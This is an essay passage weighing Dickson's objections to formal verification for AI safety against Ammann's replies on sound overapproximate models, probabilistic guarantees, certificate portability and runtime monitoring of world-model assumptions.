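In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. In his example, the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain bugs in the onboard software, but no proof covered the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

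Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that an incomplete model can still support a true guarantee. For example, it can be used to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. The model has to be a "sound overapproximation", which means it allows everything that can happen and perhaps much that cannot. Such a model also needs less data about the starting conditions, another of Dickson's concerns.

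Dickson and Ammann disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body for years, when in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise said the proposals would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replies that a model need only check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, so it has the same drawback as the robot that brakes for everyone within six metres. Ammann's reply is a good answer to the claim that a complete simulation is necessary, but nobody has yet built the simpler model.

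Dickson also takes the proponents to be promising a failure rate of zero, which is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues. Their specifications can set a permitted probability of harm, as Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment, and their bound for an imperfect model is a probability well below one.

People are harder to model than temperatures. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann had already conceded that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their actions average out. Electrical grids and supply chains are better candidates. The pedestrian model falls in between. A limit on how fast children run is easy to find and would hold in most cities, even though nobody can predict what a child will do next. Modest models like this one are probably the best place for a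 library to start.

Dickson's last objection, about portability, is that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a proof, even a correct one, describes the machine in front of them. He therefore expects proofs to need intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware can tie a certificate to a particular machine. This seems achievable for software, although Dickson is right that it takes more than the "minimal trust" that Dalrymple and colleagues hope for. Neither Dickson nor Ammann discusses the corresponding question for a shared world model, which is whether it describes the street where it is being used.

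A guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model allows, and a runtime monitor checks that condition while the system runs. Another commenter, who dismissed useful sound models as infeasible but called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, overlooked this in saying that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. In a library, monitors could also help correct the models. Each robot that recorded a person exceeding the 1 metre per second limit could report it to the supplier, who could then correct the data sheet for everyone else.
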